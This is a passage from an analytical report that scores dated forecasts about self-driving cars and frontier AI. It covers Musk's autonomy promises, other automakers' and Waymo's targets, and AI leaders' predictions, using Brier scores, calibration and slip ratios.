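Six forecasts are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the robotaxi rides had not begun, there would be no median. The method also assumes that a censored forecast has the same prospects as the others still outstanding at that ratio. That is doubtful here, because selling a subscription is much easier than building a million robotaxis. With enough data, estimating separate curves for different kinds of event would be better.

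### Supplying a missing probability

A forecast such as "by the end of 2020" doesn't state a probability. The speaker might consider the date 95 percent safe or give it even odds, so an analyst can't grade the forecast for confidence without assuming a probability. Musk has said how to read his dates. Greenberg and M. quote a 2024 post in which he said he generally aims for the "50% percentile date", so half his predictions should be late and half early. Some people instead regard his dates as marketing or as deadlines for his staff, and in 2024 a US judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over them, calling them "puffery".

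His wording often implied much more than that. In 2019 he said "for sure" about the million robotaxis, and told an interviewer that full self-driving that year was "not a question mark". Both forecasts failed. In June 2025 he gave the Austin launch date only "tentatively", and Tesla met it. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) asks what "fairly confident" and "probably" mean when Musk uses them. In these few examples, the strength of his wording seems a poor guide to whether his forecasts come true.

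As with hedged statements, the analyst can try a range of confidences. The Brier score is

Brier score = sum of (stated probability − outcome)² ÷ number of forecasts

where the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Suppose Musk was 90 percent confident each time. A hit then adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Counting all five unclear cases as hits, the score is (5 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) / 33 = 22.73 / 33, or about 0.69.

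At an assumed confidence of 60 percent, a hit adds 0.16 and a miss adds 0.36, so the score is (5 × 0.16 + 28 × 0.36) / 33 = 10.88 / 33, or about 0.33. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. With this many misses, any assumed confidence above 50 percent scores worse than 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Musk's exact confidence. An observer who had given each forecast a 15 percent chance would have scored about 0.13, though nobody could have known in advance to choose 15 percent.

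If Musk's dates really were 50 percent dates, his Brier score would be exactly 0.25 whatever happened, because a hit and a miss both add 0.25. The score would then hide the problem. A calibration curve would reveal it. To draw one, the analyst groups forecasts by stated probability and plots, for each group,

observed frequency = hits in the group ÷ forecasts in the group

against the average probability stated. For a well-calibrated forecaster the points lie on the diagonal. Musk's record gives a single point, since he has almost never stated a probability: he claims 50 percent and the observed frequency is 15 percent.

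A calibration curve needs many forecasts in each group, because even someone whose 80 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get six or fewer right out of ten about 12 percent of the time. Good calibration does not prove skill. Greenberg and M. point out that a person who answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, and claims 50 percent confidence, is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about the answers. The Brier score rewards knowledge, but it also depends on how hard the questions were, so it is unfair to compare two forecasters who answered different questions. Neither calibration nor the Brier score measures how late an event was.

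### Thirty-three statements about eight events

If the 33 forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, five or fewer hits would occur about once in 30,000 tries. That would be overwhelming evidence against Musk's claim that he gives dates he has a 50 percent chance of meeting. But the forecasts are far from independent. Seventeen of them concern the same event, a Tesla that can drive itself without supervision, and three of those 17 have the same deadline, the end of 2023. The same technical obstacle made them all fail.

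A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of c, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for Musk's forecasts, but it must be high. At 0.5, the 17 statements are worth 17/9, or about 1.9 independent forecasts. At 0.8, they are worth about 1.2.

By subject, the 33 statements reduce to about eight events. If only the first forecast of each counts, Musk failed on five:

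- automated driving for most miles
- complete autonomy
- a coast-to-coast trip
- a robotaxi network
- other carmakers coming to see the value of licensing Tesla's software

At most three were hits: the wide release of the beta, the factory delivery and the start of Cybercab production.

| Way of counting | Hits | Brier at 50% | Brier at 60% | Brier at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement, unclear cases as hits | 5 of 33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
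| Every statement, strict | 2 of 33 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| First forecast of each event | 3 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The hit rate rises from 15 to 38 percent when repeated forecasts are counted once, because Musk repeated his failed forecasts and made most of the successful ones only once. If each of the eight forecasts had a 50 percent chance of coming true, three or fewer would do so about 36 percent of the time, so this count alone does not refute his claim that his dates have even odds. If he was more confident than that, his hit rate falls further short of his expectations.

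The eight events differ in importance, though. The three hits were a release of software that drivers had to supervise, the start of a production line and one trip of about 15 miles. A regulator would care most about complete autonomy and the robotaxi network, and Musk missed the date on both.

The repeated forecasts still show how Musk revises them, because each missed date gave him a chance to learn from the error and choose a later one.

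### A date that moved with the calendar

A graph can show how a forecaster's stated horizon changes over time. If the forecaster names the right date and sticks to it, the line falls by one year every year and reaches zero when the event happens. Musk's forecasts of complete autonomy look very different.

| Forecast made | Promised | Horizon in years | Slip ratio by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
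| October 2014 | 2023 | About 9 | Above 1.3 |
| October 2015 | In about three years | 3 | Above 3.7 |
| December 2015 | In about two years | 2 | Above 5.4 |
| Spring 2017 | In about two years | 2 | Above 4.7 |
| November 2018 | 2019 | 1.2 | About 7 or more |
| July 2020 | 2020 | 0.5 | Above 13 |
| July 2023 | 2023 | 0.5 | About 7 or more |
| April 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.7 | Above 2.2 |
| December 2026 | 2027 | 1.1 | Not yet due |

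The line drops steeply from nine years to two by the end of 2015, and from 2018 it is roughly flat, always under two years. Between December 2015 and December 2026, the promised date slipped by ten years, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2027, or about eleven months for every year that passed. By the later years, a forecast of "next year" gave almost no information about how close the technology was.

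Musk's October 2014 forecast was the least wrong of those whose dates have passed. It was for a date nine years away, and within about a year he replaced it with a much earlier one.

In these ratios, complete autonomy means a car its owner can use unsupervised. A more generous criterion would be a Tesla carrying passengers in at least one place with nobody in the car supervising. Tesla met that criterion in January 2026, about ten years after the two-year forecast of December 2015, so the slip ratio would still be about 5.

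### Events under the company's control

Musk's forecasts were more accurate when the event was close and depended mainly on Tesla's own decisions. On 12 October 2020 he said that a limited FSD beta would come out on 20 October, and it did. Hudson Labs counts this forecast as correct but notes that he was predicting a release, not autonomous capability.

Having control over an outcome was not enough to make Musk punctual. The first 47 forecasts in the Hudson Labs table run from February 2019 to January 2022. Forty-four have a clear verdict, and eight of those (18 percent) were hits. Eleven of the 44 concern self-driving ability, robotaxis or the beta, and the beta release is the only hit among them. Of the other 33, on factories, sales, batteries and similar matters, seven (21 percent) were hits. Tesla missed three successive dates for an investor event about batteries, although the pandemic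 may explain part of that delay.

The bigger difference is that ordinary projects usually got finished. The battery event and the Model S Plaid each had a slip ratio of 1.5, and the Cybertruck pickup had one of about 1.9. For most forecasts of unsupervised driving from the same years, the slip ratio has only a known lower limit. A regulator could plan around a factory that takes twice as long as promised, but an open-ended delay is much harder to plan for.

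Control also lets the company keep a date by delivering less, as the Austin launch of June 2025 shows. Musk had announced in January that an unsupervised paid service would start in June. *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that nearly a dozen cars started carrying passengers that month, but only people Tesla had invited could ride. People had staked $7.2 million on a June launch on the betting website Polymarket, whose rules excluded invitation-only programs. With hours left, bettors put the chance of a qualifying launch at 2 percent.

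Polymarket's criterion was stricter than Musk's forecast, since he had not promised in January 2025 that anyone could ride. But he had said "unsupervised", and although Tesla launched on time, it put a monitor with an emergency-stop button in each car. The launch therefore missed the part of the forecast that mattered for safety rules. The first rides without a monitor came in January 2026, about twelve months after Musk had forecast them within five, which gives a slip ratio of about 2.4.

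### Tesla's driverless service in December 2026

By early December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were operating without safety supervisors aboard in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report from the company's annual meeting. Texas had registered 1,958 Tesla robotaxis by 4 December, though registration does not show how many were carrying passengers. *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026) gives Tesla's total as 10 million driverless miles. The figure had been about 3.3 million in October, so either the service grew very fast or the two numbers count different things.

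Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, wrote in October that most of Tesla's service areas covered small parts of their cities and that the cars largely stayed off highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give California's motor vehicle department the data it requires for systems above Level 2.

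This is a Level 4 service on the SAE scale. It shows that a Tesla can carry paying passengers in a chosen area without anyone supervising from inside, which many critics had doubted. It also provides an outcome date for Musk's September 2025 forecast that there should be no safety driver by the end of that year. If a few cars are enough, Tesla was about three weeks late and the slip ratio is about 1.2. If the whole Austin fleet has to qualify, the date is probably closer to August 2026, when *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously, and the slip ratio is about 3. The service does not settle the forecasts about privately owned cars, which still need a driver's supervision.

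Several forecasts fall due on 31 December 2026.

| Forecast | Position in early December | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the Cybercab is in production in 2026 | Production began in April | Hit |
| April 2025: millions of Teslas drive fully autonomously in the second half of 2026 | Under 2,000 registered in Texas, which has five of the eight cities | Miss |
| July 2025: owners can add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026 | Tesla now expects this in the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert) | Miss |
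| January 2026: fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the US and in dozens of major cities, pending approval | Eight cities in two states with about a sixth of the US population | Miss |
| Late 2026: Tesla sells Cybercabs to individuals by the end of the year | Tesla planned a small number of sales in December (刘) | Open |

The forecast for a quarter to half of the country depended on regulatory approval, so Tesla could argue that it is void. That argument would be hard to accept in full, because Tesla had not launched the service in Las Vegas, which had approved it, and had chosen not to supply the data in California.

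The Cybercab forecast needs a precise criterion before the year ends, because a single sale to a customer would literally satisfy it, even if the buyer could not use the car. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that the car runs only inside Tesla's mapped zones and has no controls for an owner to drive it elsewhere. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued in October that buyers would not be able to use it at all.

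Musk also hoped that China and the whole European Union would approve the supervised FSD software in December. In January he had expected both approvals in February, 刘 recalls. By the autumn only nine EU countries had approved it, according to Ehsan, so the February forecast failed even though Tesla had made progress. The December date doesn't count as a firm forecast because Musk expressed it only as a hope.

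At the same meeting, on 3 December 2026, Musk attached a probability to a date, which he has rarely done. Ehsan reports that Musk was 99 percent confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) adds that he said actual availability would depend on regulators. He was therefore forecasting what the system could do, so a lack of permits would not excuse a failure.

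The forecast still needs a test, because nobody can check every road on Earth. A reasonable test would be whether, by 31 December 2027, the same software has completed unsupervised trips on public or test roads in a preselected sample of countries, including ones with snow, poor lane markings and left-hand traffic, and crashed no more often than human drivers. Tesla's own plan is much narrower. In October it expected owners' cars to drive unsupervised in 2027 only where its robotaxis already operate. The forecast will add 0.0001 to the sum in Musk's Brier score if it comes true and 0.98 if it fails, where the maximum is 1.

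## The record of other self-driving developers

Most of the industry missed its dates in the same years as Musk, though his were unusually bold. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and he judged that none of those 18 had come true, even late.

That result depends partly on Brooks's strict criterion. He does not count a taxi as driverless if remote staff sometimes tell it what to do. The SAE standard allows remote advice at Level 4, as long as nobody drives the car remotely. The developers' record is poor but more varied by the SAE criterion.

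### Thirteen dated forecasts

The table below covers forecasts from the best-known developers. Nissan (2013), Toyota (2015) and Honda (2017) published theirs as press releases, and Electrek (2016) reprinted Ford's release. Zimmer wrote Lyft's forecast himself in *Lyft Co-Founder*. The wording is less certain for Baidu's forecast, which Gizmodo reported, and Volvo's, which The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Look ma, no hands*. Luminar's forecast comes from an interview in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump* (Vanian, 2020). The other rows paraphrase companies' remarks in public or to investors. "By 2020" means by the end of 2020, and the ratios use 5 December 2026 as their end date.

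| Forecast | Horizon in years | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Google: ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | 5 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| August 2013, Nissan: several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" by 2020 | 7.3 | Drivers must still supervise Nissan's cars | Above 1.8 |
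| October 2015, Toyota: products based on its highway test car by around 2020 | 5.2 | On sale in Japan in spring 2021, with the driver supervising | About 1.05 |
| 2015, Baidu: driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | 5 to 6 | Baidu runs driverless taxis but sells no such car | About 2 or more |
| August 2016, Ford: a high-volume Level 4 car in commercial ride service in 2021 | 5.4 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 | Above 1.9 |
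| August 2016, Volvo: a driverless car by 2021 | 5.4 | Not yet | Above 1.9 |
| September 2016, Lyft: driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | 5 | Not yet | Above 2.0 |
| June 2017, Honda: highway driving in 2020 that needs no monitoring in congestion | 3.6 | On the market in March 2021 | About 1.05 |
| November 2017, General Motors (GM): its Cruise unit runs driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | 2.1 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022, never at scale | 2.2 for the first paid rides |
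| January 2018, Uber: self-driving cars in regular service within about 18 months | 1.5 | Driverless Waymo cars joined Uber's app in Phoenix in October 2023 | 3.8 |
| March 2018, Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis by about 2022 | 4.8 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 | Above 1.8 |
| May 2020, Luminar, a sensor maker: Volvo sells cars by 2022 that let people sleep on freeways | 2.6 | Not yet | Above 2.5 |
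| July 2021, Aurora: driverless trucks in commercial service by late 2023 | 2.5 | Service began in Texas around the start of May 2025 | 1.5 |

None of the 13 predictions came true on time if the deadlines are read strictly, although Toyota's "around 2020" arguably covers a launch in early 2021. Several were more goals than forecasts. Ford announced an "intent", Toyota an "aim" and Luminar's chief executive a "hope". Lyft's Zimmer was firmer, writing that driverless cars "will" provide most rides, but his prediction was no more accurate.

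### The forecasts that came close

Honda's forecast was nearly right because it was narrow. The company specified that drivers would no longer have to watch the road in congested highway traffic. Automotive Fleet's *Honda Targets 2025 for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reported a target of SAE Level 3 by 2020. The system reached the market about three months late, and Honda planned to make only 100 cars with it. Producing a small number of cars that can drive themselves in slow highway traffic is much easier than producing a taxi that can drive itself throughout a city.

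In the same speech, Honda's chief executive said the company would strive for the "technological establishment" of Level 4 in personal cars by around 2025. No Honda on sale can drive at Level 4. The forecast is hard to score because the phrase might cover a prototype, but anyone who expected a product was wrong. The speech's other date, for a nearer and more limited ability, was much more accurate.

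Toyota's record also looks better in its original wording. IEEE Spectrum recalled a promise of self-driving cars, but Toyota's aim was to launch products based on a car that could drive itself on highways, from the on-ramp to the off-ramp. *Stepping Into SAE Level 3* (2021) describes the systems that Honda and Toyota then released together in Japan, and notes that such products can blur the line between Levels 2 and 3. Toyota's system still needed a driver to supervise it.

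Nissan began with a broader promise and soon narrowed it. Its 2013 release said the technology would offer "true independence and mobility" to people who were old or disabled, which implies a car that needs no driver. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?*, the company's chief executive said about a year later that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous. Nissan met its date if hands-off highway driving under supervision counts, because it put such a system on sale in Japan in 2019, but it has not yet met the original promise to old and disabled people.

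Aurora's trucks were about 16 months late. The company began on a single route between Dallas and Houston, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The computer still did the driving, but the launch would count as later under a criterion that required an empty seat.

### First rides and ordinary use

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "ordinary people" would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. The slip ratio for this forecast depends heavily on how widely available the technology had to be. If serving the public in one suburb is enough, the ratio is 1.6. If he meant ordinary people in most American towns, it is already above 2.8, because most towns still have no such service.

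Cruise first charged for driverless rides about two and a half years after the date GM had forecast. It never reached the scale that GM had described to investors, and GM closed its taxi business in December 2024.

Lyft's forecast was about scale from the start. In 2016 it expected self-driving cars to handle most rides within five years. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025, which did not happen. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) lists his intermediate steps as driverless cars on fixed routes in 2017, then on changeable routes below 25 miles per hour in 2018. Staged forecasts like this are useful to a regulator because it can check the early steps before the main deadline. By the end of 2018 Lyft had no service running without safety drivers, so it was behind schedule three years before that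 deadline. A later slide deck by Castor, promoting Lyft's new self-driving unit, still gave the timeline as "within five years".

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. It was in five cities at the start of the year. In October it had 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion in one week at the end of October.

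The best figures on rides come from California, where companies must report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But a weak July and August left the third-quarter total 3 percent below the second quarter's, and 47.9 percent of the miles had no passenger aboard.

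Waymo's recent targets can be scored separately.

| Target | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Both opened that year | Hit |
| Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026 | All open by 1 September | Hit |
| Washington, D.C. in 2026 | Not among the 14 cities open in early September | Doubtful |
| London in 2026 | Still a plan in October | Doubtful |
| A million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Probably between 650,000 and 950,000 in September | Open |
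| 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 | 4,000 in October | Unlikely |
| 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 | 4,000 in October | Not yet due |

Waymo's forecast of five new cities for 2026 clearly came true, and it opened in others too. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays city-by-city estimates that also include Nashville and Denver, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September. Some openings were gradual. San Antonio had riders earlier in the year, but the service opened to everyone there on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The forecast is correct on either date, since both fall in 2026.

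Waymo made these promises about a year ahead, for something it was already doing elsewhere. They are evidence that Waymo can repeat a service in another warm city, but only weak evidence of how well it forecasts new abilities. Brooks noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, and Denver will now be a test case.

The ride target is harder to check because Waymo does not report weekly rides by city. By Herger's figures, at least 2,100 of the cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If the other cars are as busy as those, 4,000 cars would provide about 680,000 rides a week. Herger suggests a higher figure in the headline, 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week.

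*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) attributes the fleet targets to unnamed sources, so they are internal goals, not public forecasts. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and added roughly 150 a month up to October 2026. To reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, it would have to add about 1,700 a month, unless thousands of finished cars are already waiting. The goal for 2027 is 20,000 cars, the same number Waymo gave in 2018 for about 2022. If Waymo meets the new date, the slip ratio of the old plan will be about 2.

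### What the cautious insiders said

Some people in the industry publicly expressed doubts at the height of the optimism. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5 driving, and nearly ten years later there is still no Level 5 car. In June 2019 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said a car that could drive anywhere at any time of year was "probably never going to happen", as Automotive World reports.

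Pratt's and Krafcik's statements are easier to get right than dated promises. Pratt gave no date, and Krafcik's "never" can only be proved wrong. Krafcik was also less cautious about scale, since his company made the plan for 20,000 Jaguars.

Cautious forecasts were more useful when they specified what would happen and what would take time. In a 2017 report quoted by Gizmodo, the consulting firm McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles to appear within five years, at first only for specific uses in specific areas, and warned that validating them might take years. Waymo's 2020 Phoenix service closely matches that description.

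Sceptics can be wrong too. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major US city before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still objected to its remote helpers and said the cars stopped in fewer places than human drivers would. A regulator who had relied on his date would have been unprepared for the service.

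### Why driverless cars took longer

Engineers most often blame rare situations. In Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering said that a car could get 80 percent of the way very quickly, but that the rest would take longer because the only acceptable number of accidents was zero. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco darkened thousands of traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. According to Brooks, so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cars had handled dark signals before, but this time hundreds of cars encountered them at once.

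Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed remote help every few miles. The California figures suggest they needed it much less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. That count may leave out advice given to a moving car, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

A company may build a car that is safe enough before it can prove that it is. The head of Foretellix, which sells testing software, told Autocar that developers "don't know when they're done". Proof requires a lot of driving because fatal crashes are rare. If they happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the mid-2010s. At that rate, the chance of having no fatal crash falls to 5 percent only after 275 million miles, a figure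 that the research organization RAND published in 2016. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need about two years to drive that far. Few developers had driven a tenth of that distance when their deadlines arrived. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so developers could use them as evidence sooner, but then they had to assume that fewer small crashes meant fewer deaths.

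High costs made it harder for developers to survive the delays. The founder of Starsky Robotics, a trucking firm that closed in 2020, told Vanian that "exponential increases" in the cost of improving its AI were one reason for the closure. Ford and Volkswagen shared the expense of Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, but still closed it in 2022. In 2026 alone, Waymo raised $16 billion in equity and borrowed $5 billion.

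Crashes ended or interrupted several programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, two months after the company's 18-month forecast, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Brooks says the company had not been entirely open about its safety problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also lists traffic jams and interference with emergency crews among the authorities' concerns.

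The order of events helps to separate these causes. GM's 2019 date had passed almost four years before the Cruise crash, so the crash cannot explain why Cruise was late. Ford's chief executive said in 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and Argo's head said that year that the 2021 car would work only in part of a city, at limited speed. Ford had thus lowered its expectations three years before it closed Argo. In both cases, the loss of money or permits explains why the forecast event never happened, but not why it was late. The pandemic also came after GM's date. IEEE Spectrum reports that it stopped road tests with safety drivers in March 2020. This could account for a few months of Honda's and Toyota's delays, but not for delays of several years.

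Rare situations and the difficulty of validation best explain the early missed forecasts. Waymo had more money than almost any rival and no comparable crash, yet its first public driverless service came about three years later than Brin's remark implied.

### Whether regulation was holding companies back

Driverless services arrived late even in states that required no permits, which suggests that permits were not the main obstacle. Arizona welcomed tests from 2015, but Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public there until October 2020. In 2017, Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles. Aurora chose Texas for its trucks and still missed its target date by more than a year.

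Honda's case is similar. On 11 November, seven weeks before the forecast's deadline, Honda (2020) announced that Japan's transport ministry had approved its Level 3 system. The remaining delay was the time Honda took to bring the car to market. But the approval depended on a change to Japan's traffic law earlier that year, so the forecast would have failed if the legislature had been slower.

GM had a better reason to complain about regulation. In 2018 it asked the US government for permission to use a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and it never got that permission. When GM abandoned a later model of that kind in 2024, it cited regulatory uncertainty. The lack of permission delayed the vehicle design, but it didn't delay the driverless taxi service GM had forecast, because its subsidiary Cruise could run the service with ordinary cars that had steering wheels, and eventually did.

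Audi's Level 3 system is the strongest example of regulatory delay. Autocar reports that Audi offered the technology on its top models from 2017, but that Europe had still not approved it in 2019. Audi dropped the feature in 2020 without ever selling a car in which drivers could use it. No authority tested the system, so nobody can say whether it would have passed.

Permits matter more to launch dates once the technology works. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there about two weeks later, so the cars were evidently ready before the permit was. In Washington, D.C., the law still required a person behind the wheel when Waymo announced its 2026 launch, so regulation would probably be the cause if Waymo missed that date. But Waymo knew the rule when it gave the date, so it was also predicting what the city council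 would do.

### Slip ratios for technical and scale claims

Eleven of the 13 forecasts include a technical claim, which is a claim that a product or service would exist. Six of the 11 predicted events have happened, with slip ratios from about 1.05 to 3.8. The other five are censored, with slip ratios of at least 1.8 to 2.5. The Kaplan-Meier median is 2.2, compared with 4.0 for the six Tesla forecasts.

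That median depends heavily on which developers have given up. The method treats Ford's car as late, although Ford has abandoned it. Counting the car as never delivered leaves the median at 2.2, but if Nissan, Volvo or Baidu has also given up, the median rises to 3.8. A reasonable working range for technical claims is 1 to 4, with the low end applying only to limited products like Honda's.

No scale claim in the table has come true. The slip ratio is above 1.8 for Waymo's claim of 20,000 cars, above 2.0 for Lyft's claim of a majority of rides and above 4.3 for GM's claim of taxis at scale. An analyst can use 2 as a minimum for such claims but can't derive a maximum from these data.

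These numbers are rough because the 13 forecasts are not a random sample and most of the companies faced the same technical obstacle in the same decade. With an average correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the 13 forecasts provide about as much information as two independent ones.

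## The record of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have met more of their forecast dates than the self-driving companies did, at least for technical abilities forecast about a year ahead. Their forecasts about AI at work have been less accurate, and their best-known forecast about jobs is not due until 2030. Several outside panels have made numerical forecasts on similar questions, and most of them expected slower progress than occurred.

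### Seventeen dated forecasts

Much of the wording in the table below comes from jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year and who rejected line counts when grading Amodei's forecast about code. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei, Musk and Altman from the same period. Altman's forecasts about agents and novel insights come from two 2025 essays, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*. Bold claims are probably overrepresented in the table too, since jessicata warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to have high expectations of AI.

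| Kind | Forecast | Due | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | March 2024, Musk: AI is "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Ability | January 2025, Amodei: AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Ability | January 2025, Hassabis: AGI is probably three to five years away | January 2030 | Not yet due |
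| Ability | Early 2025, Altman: AGI probably arrives during President Trump's term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Ability | March 2025, Anthropic: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Ability | June 2025, Altman: 2026 will likely bring systems that can find novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
| Ability | 2025, Musk: AI is smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet due, almost certain to miss |
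| Ability | September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic: models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met at 50 percent success |
| Ability | October 2025, OpenAI: an automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Disputed |
| Ability | October 2025, OpenAI: an automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Ability | November 2025, OpenAI: AI can make "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met and far exceeded |
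| Ability | Around the start of 2026, Musk: AGI in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due, likely to stay disputed |
| Work | January 2025, Altman: AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Work | March 2025, Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of the code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Work | April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta: AI writes most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Due, but unresolved without a figure for those projects |
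| Work | January 2026, Amodei: AI might do most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Economy | May 2025, Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |

Eight of the 17 forecasts have reached their dates or already come true. Three of those are hits, two are misses, and three are disputed or unresolved.

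OpenAI's forecast of an automated research intern is the hardest to grade. Altman announced it as a goal and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He also called it "plausible" (Cawley, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, 2026). In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs that a person assigns and directs, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

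That definition does not include a threshold for meeting it. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people still set research priorities and that planning made up a minimal share of the work they gave to agents. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

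Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. As an OpenAI employee, he has a reason to favor its model, but he also knows what its interns do. The goal was met if "intern" means someone who needs regular correction, but not if it means someone who should be able to finish several days' work alone.

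Altman's forecast about agents has a similar problem, and the word "may" makes it a hedged statement. He wrote that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025*, takes Altman to have meant agents that are given projects as a human employee would be, but accepts that coding agents had become very good at multi-step programming problems. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, so agents had arguably joined one occupation.

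### AGI dates that move

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI will need a resolution criterion within months. The company listed four abilities:

- matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines
- using every interface available to a person doing digital work
- reasoning alone through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- interfacing with the physical world

One reader of jessicata's list pointed out that matching a Nobel laureate is a lower bar than it seems, because a model would have to do only what a laureate can do in days or perhaps weeks, whereas the discoveries that win the prize take years. A fair criterion would require all four abilities in one system, because Anthropic listed them together.

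In June 2026, Amodei forecast another year or two, which moves this date to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is roughly 3 to 15 months later than Anthropic had forecast 15 months earlier. At the upper end, the date slipped as fast as Musk's date for complete autonomy.

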